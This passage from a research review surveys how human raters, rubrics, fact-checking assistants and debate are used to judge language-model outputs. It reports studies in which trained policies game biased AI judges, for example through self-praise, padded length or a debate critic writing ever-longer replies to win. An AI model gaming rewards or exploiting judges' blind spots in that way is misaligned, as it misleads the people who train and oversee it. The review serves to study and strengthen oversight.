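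If half of all errors are confidently worded, the panel appears slightly better than one rater, missing 38% of errors instead of 40%, but nearly all the errors it misses are confidently worded. If optimisation then makes all errors confidently worded, one rater misses 60% and the panel misses 73%. Hiring more raters would therefore make the problem worse just when the third claim predicts that it matters most.

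### Is a person an independent anchor?

People can share mistakes with each other and still be a useful check on models, provided they don't share the models' mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that people's mistakes should overlap less with a model's than another model's would, because people and models learn in different ways, from different data and for different purposes. One piece of evidence is that altered images that reliably fool neural networks affect people much less, and only when people have very little time to look.

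Studies of puzzles give the argument some support:

- In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models agreed with each other about which word puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people. They usually missed words such as "data" and "papa", which people found easy.
- *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on puzzles that people found easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had got wrong.
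- *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models did not get reliably better at predicting which questions students find hard. They moved towards a consensus of their own.

So people and models partly differ in what they find hard. Schemes that send each item to the better judge, human or model, depend on this difference. But these studies measured how hard a problem was to solve, not how hard it was to spot an error in a convincing answer. A rater who can solve a puzzle may still overlook a false claim in a fluent paragraph.

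In Kohli's data, panels of ten human labels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This seems to favour people more directly, but the study treated whatever most of the 100 people chose as the correct answer. A mistake that most people made would have counted as correct, so the estimate can't reveal a cue that misleads people in general.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring independence for each pair of writer and checker by dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's errors by its miss rate on errors from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. The checker in the first section's example missed 40% of confident errors and 22.5% of an even mixture, so its ratio would be about 1.8 for a writer that makes only confident errors. The ratio can also change with the procedure, because people who see a model's verdict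 before forming their own view tend to adopt its assumptions.

A reward model also learns from people's choices, and whether people can expose its errors depends on the cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters rejected jargon that reward models often preferred, so their judgments could have exposed that error. The same raters could not have exposed a bias toward lists, because they and the reward models both chose lists about 90% of the time.

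The same problem affects panels that combine people and models. People and models can correct gaps in each other's knowledge, but not a preference for confident wording that they share. Correcting that preference requires at least one judgement from a procedure that the wording can't influence, such as running a program's tests or checking each claim against a source. A person can also provide this judgement if someone first rewrites the claims in a neutral tone.

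## Scoring answers singly, comparing pairs or using checklists

A developer who can't find judges free of a shared cue can still change the task the judges are given. Raters can score each answer by itself, choose between two answers, or work through a list of specific points (a *rubric*). Reward models usually learn from choices between pairs, partly because people find it easier to say which answer is better than to put a number on either. But the choice may also be easier because raters can make it without checking anything. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives the example of annotators who don't understand a piece of code and judge it by its style instead.

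### The same rewording under two questions

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether scoring answers singly or comparing them in pairs changes how much a surface cue affects the verdict. They built a set of 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. They took answers that followed all three instructions and had a model reword them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open-weight AI judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, then had to assess only whether an answer followed the instructions, so the original and reworded versions deserved the same verdict.

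When the judges scored each version separately from 1 to 7, the two scores were equal in 85–93% of cases. When the judges saw both versions together, they called a tie in only 2–7% of cases, although the prompt offered that option.

The second test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions with answers from six models. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, reworded the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers and in about 9% when they scored them singly. The three kinds of rewording had almost the same average effect, and large judges were no more resistant to them than small ones.

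These figures probably overstate the advantage of single scores. A score can rise without overtaking the other answer's score, so the 9% leaves out many smaller effects. In the first test, both versions followed every instruction and probably scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for a score to rise. There was also no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some preferences may have changed because of the rewording rather than its tone. All the judges were models.

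A high tie rate also means little by itself, since a judge that gave every answer a 6 would always produce ties. Tripathi and colleagues therefore compared answers that followed all the instructions with answers that broke one, two or three of them. When the tone was unchanged, both single scoring and pairwise comparison generally identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several instructions. When the researchers made the faulty answer assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if it broke only one or two instructions, while single scores stayed about as accurate as before. The single scores therefore reflected real differences between answers, at least when the fault was as plain as a broken formatting rule.

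### Why a comparison leaves the cue to decide

Suppose a judge likes assertive wording enough to add 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, then rounds to a whole number. If the unrounded scores are spread evenly between whole numbers, the bonus raises the final score 30% of the time and has no effect the other 70%. But when the judge compares two otherwise identical answers, the assertive one wins every time unless the judge is willing to call a tie. Rounding single scores would hide a real quality difference of 0.3 points just as often as it hides this bias.

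Rounding doesn't keep the bias out of training, though. Assertive answers still score 0.3 points higher on average, and a reward model fitted to the scores would learn that difference. But the scores preserve the size of the bonus, so an answer that is better by a full point still scores higher than a more assertive one.

Choices between pairs can lose this information. If the assertive version wins all 100 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula has no finite best-fitting lead, because a larger lead always fits slightly better. Recording ties would help, but the formula does not allow for them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, for example, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) removed all ties before training a reward model on comparisons.

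A fixed bonus can explain the missing ties but not the whole fall in accuracy. If breaking an instruction lowers a score by a full point, a bonus of 0.3 can't make up for it under either method. Seeing two answers side by side seems to have made the judges give more weight to tone, or check the instructions less carefully.

Comparing pairs has an advantage when both answers contain the cue, because the leniency that Steyvers and colleagues measured then applies to both and cancels out. If training makes a policy word every answer confidently, comparisons could become the safer method for that cue.

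### Scores and comparisons from people

The difference in ties was much smaller in an experiment with people. Bansal and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score answers from an early model, Alpaca 7B, on a seven-point scale, and another group compare the same answers in 500 pairs. The two answers received equal scores in 40.8% of pairs, and the group comparing them directly called a tie in 30.9%.

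The two methods gave the same result in only 40.6% of pairs, not far above the 33% expected if they were unrelated. Most of the conflicts involved a tie under one method, and the methods chose opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs. Some of the conflict comes from ordinary disagreement between people. When a fourth person made the same comparisons as three others, they agreed with the majority only 62.7% of the time, even when a tie called by just one side counted as half an agreement.

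The researchers' explanation is unclear. In their summary, they say people gave dense answers higher scores but preferred accurate answers when comparing pairs. Yet in one of their worked examples, the dense answer won the comparison and received a poor score. The experiment had no gold label and didn't deliberately vary any cue, so it can't show which method is less biased. Length made no visible difference, since chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, but the researchers had limited all answers to 128 tokens.

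The form of the question also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on an AI judge's scores or comparisons, then used each model to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the answers picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time and those picked by the score-trained model won 39.2%. When people scored the answers instead, the two methods were almost level. A developer who asks the same kind of question in training and testing may therefore overestimate how much a model has improved.

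Experts can agree more closely when they compare items than when they score them singly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both methods, with five experts for each type of painting. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Each expert judged each painting many more times when comparing, but comparisons still produced closer agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

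One reason is that people use scales differently. One expert's 3 may be another's 4, even if both would put the paintings in the same order. A comparison avoids this problem, but it can also increase agreement by making a shared cue easier to see. Zhao and colleagues' result doesn't show that comparisons are more accurate, because they had no independent record of which paintings were better, and for questions of taste there may not be one.

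An experiment with lawyers shows that agreement and accuracy can differ widely. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers either compared answers in pairs or scored each one against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. The lawyers ranked the intended better answer first 66.9% of the time when comparing pairs and 54.2% of the time when using rubrics. Comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes, and rubric scoring took 4.7.

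However, the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Raters who always chose the longer answer would have agreed with each other every time and appeared almost perfectly accurate. To test the role of length, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, roughly reversing the original difference in length. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

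The researchers separated the effect of length, $L$, from everything else, $Q$, by assuming that reversing the lengths changes only the sign of $L$:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. About two-thirds of the lawyers' success above chance was associated with length, and with equal lengths they would have preferred the excellent answer about 57% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the remaining share, about a third, is 6–57%. The longer rewrites may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers had good reason to choose them.

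No one marked the rewritten answers against the rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether length would have affected rubric marks less. On about three-quarters of the rubrics' individual points, answers of different quality also earned the same marks, so most of the points could not have helped to tell the answers apart. None of these human studies tested the same change of tone both when scoring answers singly and when comparing pairs, as Tripathi and colleagues did with AI judges.

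### What a checklist changes

A rubric could reduce the effect of style by directing attention to particular parts of an answer. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) gives some indirect support for this. Human marks correlated with essay length at 0.71 in a dataset where each essay got one overall mark, and at 0.18 in a second dataset, which the study used for marking by separate criteria. The two datasets contain different essays, though, so the form of marking may not be the cause. For a language model's marks, the correlations differed much less, at 0.39 and 0.33.

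The precision of the criteria also seems to matter. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) tried to mislead AI judges by exploiting gaps in their marking instructions. This misled one judge in 27% of attempts on creative writing tasks, where the criteria were broad. It hardly ever worked on role-playing tasks, where the instructions specified how many points to deduct for each fault. The judges also tended to give similar marks on every criterion, even when an answer was clearly weaker on some. People do this too, and psychologists call it the halo effect. A confident tone can therefore raise an answer's marks on many criteria at once, so a long list may be little better than a single overall verdict.

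Two experiments suggest that the benefit comes from what a rubric contains, not from its form as a list. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gave AI judges six handwritten checks as a yes-or-no list, a single paragraph or a set of five-point scales. With all three forms, the judges accepted 96–98% of correct reports and rejected every flawed one. With twelve checks written by a model, they also rejected every flawed report, but accepted only 4–8% of correct ones. With a generic five-point scale, where only a 5 counted as a pass, individual judges accepted from 12.5% to 79.2% of correct reports.

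*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested the effects of the scoring criteria and the official answer separately. Six AI judges marked answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Lin measured reliability as the share of variation in marks that came from differences between answers rather than between judges. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, so the judges did not need the criteria to mark consistently when they had the official answer. When they had neither, reliability fell to 0.628 and marks rose by 7.4% of the maximum.

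Lin found no sign that the judges preferred long answers when using the full rubric. Longer answers to the same question tended to get higher marks, but the pattern did not hold when comparing the models that wrote them. Lin did not test length directly by padding answers without changing their content, so this evidence is weaker than a direct test would provide.

Rubrics don't remove every bias. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which AI judges favoured answers from their own model family even when the criteria were objective. The judges marked failed criteria as met up to half of the time.

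### Training against a checklist

A rubric that works on ordinary answers may fail when it is used to train a policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by building a known bias into the AI judging. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a particular feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. The researchers recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

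The policy, Qwen3 4B, exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of the four features and two datasets, starting after 68 to 478 training steps. Within each dataset, it exploited a feature sooner if that feature had tended to appear in successful answers early in training. Cues such as confidence are therefore a particular concern, because they often accompany good answers and training could reinforce them along with those answers before the policy had learned to use them on their own.

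Models that learned to exploit the judge's bias did worse on related tasks. After training on medical questions, the model scored 47.4 on a medical benchmark when the training judge had no added bias and 36.1 when it rewarded self-praise. On a benchmark where an AI judge compared pairs of answers, some of the affected models showed little or no loss. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that this judge favored the same features. The experiment used one small model and added the bonus outside the rubric, so it shows what can happen when a judge is biased but doesn't measure how biased rubric judges normally are.

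Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied AI judges to which no bias had been deliberately added. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the rubric items that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o mini, all three rejected 39% of the newly credited medical items at the start and 65% at the end. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

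The two training judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit to an answer that met only some of an item's several requirements. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a claim without the support the item required. In the other 29%, it accepted something related but not specific enough.

Training with the stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. In the medical run that used it, the three checking models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

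Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely explanation in the rubrics. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that require a claim to be true or something to be absent carried 8.6%. During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but the share they satisfied of the second kind fell slightly. They also grew longer and contained more false claims.

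Suppose a rubric has nine items that ask whether an answer mentions a topic and one that asks whether its claims are true, all with equal weight. A short, accurate answer that covers five topics scores 6 out of 10, while a long answer that covers eight topics and contains a false claim scores 8. Even if the judge applies the rubric perfectly, a policy trained on these scores would learn to write longer answers and check its claims less. The evidence for this is correlational, however, because the researchers did not change the weights and retrain the policy.

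### Items that require a check

The table gives examples of items that a rater can answer from appearance and items that require a check.

| Checklist item | What the rater can rely on |
|---|---|
| Uses headings and lists | Layout |
| Advises the user to see a doctor | A stock sentence |
| Mentions side effects | A keyword, whether or not the claims are true |
| Explains the cause clearly and accurately | An overall impression |
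| Contains no factual errors | An overall impression, unless the rater looks things up |
| Gives the adult daily limit for paracetamol as 4 g | The number in the answer, compared with the item |
| Cites a trial that reports the stated result | The trial report |
| Returns 0 for an empty list | The program's output |

The item about factual errors doesn't specify where to look, although it looks like the strictest in the table. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had a similar task, and confident wording still affected which errors they marked. The last three items are harder to answer from tone because each gives the rater something to compare the answer with. The paracetamol item also includes the correct value, the kind of information that changed the results in Lin's experiment.

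Rubric writers can fix some of the faults that Mahmoud and colleagues found by splitting compound items into separate ones and asking raters to quote the passage that satisfies each. They can also penalize false claims heavily enough to outweigh extra coverage. But they can only provide correct values for facts they expect an answer to mention. A policy's answer may contain a made-up statistic that no item covers, and the rater then has to spot the claim and look for evidence about it.

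## Helping human fact-checkers: evidence, verdicts and opposing arguments

Checking a claim takes time, and an AI assistant can do much of the searching. It can also give the rater its own verdict, which takes only a second to read. But a rater who trusts a wrong verdict may miss an error they would have caught alone. Researchers call accepting an assistant's wrong verdict *over-reliance*.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which kinds of help improve fact-checking and which cause over-reliance. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict served as the gold label. These labels are probably good, but if at least two raters misjudged a sentence, their verdict would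 still count as correct.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out exact quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict, from 50% to 100%.

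### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers who could search the web but had no assistant were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of five or six workers was right on 80.6%. An appendix gives the majority's accuracy as 84.7%, still below the checker's. Handing every sentence to these workers would therefore have lowered accuracy.

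But the checker was much less accurate when its runs disagreed. Jain and colleagues kept its verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the workers' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Replacing the checker's verdicts there changes the overall accuracy by

$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) = 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

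which raises it from 87.7% to 89.3%. This *routing by confidence* works only if people and the checker fail on different sentences, the same condition that limits panels of judges. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so it might be a little smaller on new ones.

Routing also misses more than half of the checker's mistakes. The checker made about 236, and only about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences routed to people. No person would see the others, because most of the checker's runs had agreed on the wrong verdict. If a fluent but false web page misled the checker in nearly every run, routing would not catch the error.

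### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the checker could still help people with sentences where it was less accurate than they were. They divided workers into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different combinations of the checker's search results, chosen quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. One of the nine saw two opposing arguments. Every version carried a warning that the information could be misleading.

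Search results and quotations, shown without reasoning or a verdict, were the only kind of help that reliably raised accuracy on the routed sentences. The table separates the sentences the checker got right from those it got wrong.

| What workers saw | All routed sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
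| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row and the checker's 60.5% accuracy. Seeing the reasoning and verdict raised workers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the checker was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. Since the checker was wrong on about four in ten of the routed sentences, most of the benefit disappeared. The same display would look much better on a set of easier sentences, where the checker is nearly always right.

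Workers who saw the verdict and the confidence score, without any reasoning, also over-relied on the checker, even though the score on these sentences was never above 62%. When workers saw only the verdict, their accuracy on the checker's mistakes also fell. That drop was slightly too small to be statistically reliable, but this doesn't show that a verdict alone is harmless.

Quotations probably did less damage because they leave the conclusion to the rater. A quotation can be accurate and useful even when the checker misread it. In its reasoning, the checker interprets the quotations in favour of one conclusion, and a rater can follow that reasoning without opening a source. Jain and colleagues point out that their measure covers only the checker's final verdict, so "checker wrong" includes cases where the evidence was sound. The measure doesn't show how raters would cope with badly chosen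 quotations. The system guaranteed that each quotation came from a real web page, but not that the page was trustworthy or the selection fair.

Lack of effort doesn't fully explain the over-reliance. In a further test, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of workers who reached 80% accuracy. On sentences that the checker got wrong, workers without help were more accurate with this bonus (67.1%) than without it (61.4%). But even with the bonus, workers who saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse on those sentences than workers without help.

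To combine the best kind of help with majority voting, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from 264 workers who saw search results and quotations. The workers' majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the routed sentences. Routing sentences to these workers raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the sentences went to workers without help.

### Why the help stopped working

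Besides having the quotations, many workers in the second group had probably practised the task, since anyone from the earlier experiments could take part. A third round of experiments showed how much practice could matter. Workers without help were now right on 74.1% of the routed sentences, up from 67.3%. This was slightly better than less practised workers had done with quotations.

Routing sentences to these workers gave 90.3% accuracy when they had no help and 90.5% when they saw quotations, so the quotations made almost no difference. Showing them the full output, including reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

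The most likely explanation is that practised raters could find good evidence themselves, so the quotations added little, while a wrong verdict could still lead raters away from a correct judgement. However, the researchers didn't test what the workers had learned, and weaker workers may have stopped taking part.

Perhaps half or more of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% came from practice. Practised workers without help reached 90.3%, even though fewer people rated each sentence in that round. A team that tests an assistant only once, on new raters, could easily keep using it after it has stopped helping.

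The study didn't vary how the sentences were worded, so it can't show whether quotations protect raters from confident wording in particular. Quotations do give raters something to judge besides the wording.

### The same AI judge with and without the source

AI judges need evidence too, and researchers can change what these judges see while keeping everything else the same. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) did this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models judged whether each of 1,100 claims, which people had already labelled, was supported by a document.

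The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it scored lower than the cheapest judge did with it.

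One of their examples, from a different dataset, shows why. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. The reply was cautious and well written but false, because one of the passages gave a price range per square foot. The judge flagged the error once it could see the passages.

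Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The share of supported claims that a judge wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%. On news summaries, a judge without the original article flagged 93% of the false sentences but also 80% of the true ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the true sentences and slightly fewer of the false ones than before. A developer who measured only how many errors the judge caught would have preferred the judge without the article, even though it could barely tell true sentences from false ones.

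Whether the source also helps judges find more errors depends on how researchers match complaints to errors. In 400 answers with 562 human-marked errors, a small model matched the judge's complaints to 366 errors when the judge lacked the source and 514 when it had the source. A stricter method, which looked for overlap with the text the judge quoted, put the share of errors found at 95% without the source and 92% with it. But without the source, the judge had quoted so much of each answer that it covered most of the errors by chance. The result for the 1,100 labelled claims is more reliable because it needs no matching.

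A reference answer helps the judge when it settles what is correct, but misleads it when it is only one of many good answers. When the judge saw a correct human-written summary beside the news article, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618 because it flagged true sentences that the summary left out. On questions with a single correct answer, adding that answer improved the judge's results. This fits Lin's finding that official answers made marks for exam questions more consistent.

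The judge also kept 98% of its ability to find errors when it saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, though it raised somewhat more false alarms. If people respond similarly, a few well-chosen quotations could give a rater most of the useful evidence in a long document.

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a model revises its answers in response to a judge's complaints. The original answers met 84% of the requirements in users' instructions. Revisions based on complaints from a judge that was given only the answers met 70%. The figure was 87% when the researchers told the model to revise without giving it any complaints, and 90% when they gave it an exact list of the failures. Most deployed judges do see the user's request, so this is an extreme case, but hiding only the specific requirements from the judge lowered the score nearly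 as much. The reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment was similarly limited because it was never given the story.

Only 32 of the 81 predictions that the researchers wrote down in advance and tested met the thresholds they had set, so their wider theory of what judges need has weak support. The benefit of seeing the source doesn't depend on that theory.

### Two advocates instead of one

Quotations help a rater only if the right ones are selected. An assistant that is biased toward a particular verdict, or has been trained to win approval, can leave out whatever contradicts it. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* as a remedy. Two copies of a model are assigned opposite answers to a question, and each argues for its own and can rebut the other's arguments in later rounds. A judge who knows less than the debaters then picks an answer, and in training the winner earns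 the reward. The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single person or model argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge can usually ask questions. Consultancy is harsher than ordinary feedback, where models usually give correct answers more than half the time and aren't told to defend wrong ones. But it does show how judges handle a persuasive case for a wrong answer.

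Four trials have made this comparison with human judges:

- Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters, most of them students from New York University's debate team, could reveal short quotations, which the system highlighted as genuine. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater.
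- Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions, with GPT-4 Turbo on both sides.
- Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had GPT-4o argue about COVID-19 claims, citing sources. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them.
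- Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

The table gives the judges' accuracy. Where there are two figures, the first is from before they read any arguments.

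| Trial | Debate | Single advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters (2023) | 84% | 74% |
| Stories, GPT-4 (2023) | 78% | 80% |
| Stories, GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 88% | 78% |
| COVID-19, GPT-4o (2025) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Science and technology, Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

### What the opponent added

The story trials produced the highest accuracies, but their conditions also favored debate the most, because the judges couldn't see the story and had only the debaters' quotations as evidence. In the 2024 trial, judges who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time. A single advocate could also reveal evidence but chose which evidence to reveal, whereas in a debate the opponent could quote what the advocate left out. Michael and colleagues examined the mistakes judges made with a single human advocate and found that in 52% of them, the judge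 had failed to get the decisive evidence out of an advocate for the wrong answer.

Debate brought no gain with GPT-4 in 2023, partly because the model debated poorly. It quoted less evidence than human debaters and often repeated quotations. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one. Human advocates for the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time. Relying on a single advocate therefore becomes riskier as advocates become more skilled.

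Khan and colleagues tested the effect of debaters' skill. They had the model write up to 32 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive, a method called best-of-N. More persuasive arguments made an AI judge less accurate when there was a single advocate, but more accurate in debates, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more. Human judges also did worse with weaker debaters. Selecting for approval made errors easier to catch in these debates, which is an exception to the usual worry about optimisation pressure. However, the debaters could cite quotations that the judge knew to be genuine, and the researchers think this was essential.

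The COVID-19 trial shows most clearly that a single advocate can move people by similar amounts towards a right or a wrong answer. An advocate for the right answer raised judges' accuracy from 62% to 84%, while an advocate for the wrong answer lowered it from 61% to 37%, according to our calculations from the results that Rahman and colleagues report for each kind of session. Similarly, confident wording raised Steyvers and colleagues' participants' trust in both right and wrong answers. Debate made mainstream judges less likely to abandon a correct answer, which they did in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single advocate. Sceptical judges' final accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher after debate, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

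The 16-point improvement in the 2026 result calls for caution. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates and 80 judged a single advocate. Those who judged debates started at 41.3% accuracy, well below chance. If the arguments had merely confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%, which is about half of the improvement. Their final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could be due to chance. Their 9-point lead over the people who judged a single advocate could be too, since its margin is about 15 points.

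Combining several judges' verdicts helped more. In Carro and colleagues' study, the accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and giving confident judges more weight raised the final figure to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

Debate didn't consistently help the AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The two larger models already got most answers right without debate, so the arguments had more correct answers to overturn than errors to correct.

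### Debate on a fact-checking task

One group in Jain and colleagues' study saw a simple form of debate, in which the checker argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate, giving quotations, reasoning and a verdict for each side. Workers were right on 64.9% of the routed sentences, compared with 67.3% without help and 73.3% with search results and quotations alone. Accuracy with debate was statistically significantly lower than with search results and quotations, but not significantly lower than without help.

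The opposing cases did prevent over-reliance. The same reasoning and verdicts that misled workers when they saw one side did no measurable harm when they saw both. But workers also gained nothing on sentences the checker got right, so they may have ignored the help. They had about twice as much to read as any other group.

This was a weak test of debate because neither side could answer the other, and the researchers had not trained the checker to argue for both verdicts. But rebuttal may not be the only thing that matters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in earlier work a "double consultancy", which presents a case for each answer, was the strongest of the comparison methods. A more important difference may be that the workers could search the web, whereas judges in the story trials depended on the debaters for every fact. Debate is more useful when judges cannot check the facts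 themselves than when checking is possible but slow.

### When opposition cancels a persuasive cue

Suppose that the evidence shifts a judge's log-odds by 1 towards the right answer, and that polished writing shifts them by $c$ towards whichever side uses it. If a single advocate is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(1+c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(1-c), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

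The first part covers advocates for the right answer, and the second covers advocates for the wrong one. In a debate, accuracy is $\sigma(1 + c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{wrong}})$, where $c_{\text{right}}$ and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ measure how polished each side's writing is.

Without polish, the judge is right 73% of the time with either a single advocate or a debate. If $c$ is 2, the judge rejects only 27% of a single advocate's false answers, and overall accuracy falls to 61%. Accuracy in a debate stays at 73% if both sides are equally polished, but falls to 27% if only the wrong side is polished.

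Both sides need to be equally polished within each debate, not just on average across debates. If only one side, chosen at random, is polished in each debate, accuracy is again 61%, no better than with a single advocate. In ordinary use, a correct answer may need qualifications that a false one can leave out, in which case confident wording would repeatedly favour the wrong side.

Length can be balanced with a word limit. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges preferred longer arguments, even when they were weaker, so the researchers rejected any debate argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. The judges also favoured one position, so the researchers showed them each debate twice, with the sides swapped. Tone is harder to equalise because a program can't measure it as easily as it can count words.

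Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show what can happen when a model learns during training to use a cue that favours one side. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker AI judge. The model played both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. The critic received whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost.

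In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies until it won on almost every problem, because the judge preferred long text. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably end this way unless developers restrict the players.

They capped the critic's replies at 150 words, and debate then worked better than training without a critic, where the judge's reward rose while the solver's accuracy eventually fell. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Debate training also used a learning rate a quarter as large and spent half of each batch on the critic, so slower training may explain some of the delay in exploiting the judge. The word limit also has a drawback, because some real errors take more than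 150 words to explain.

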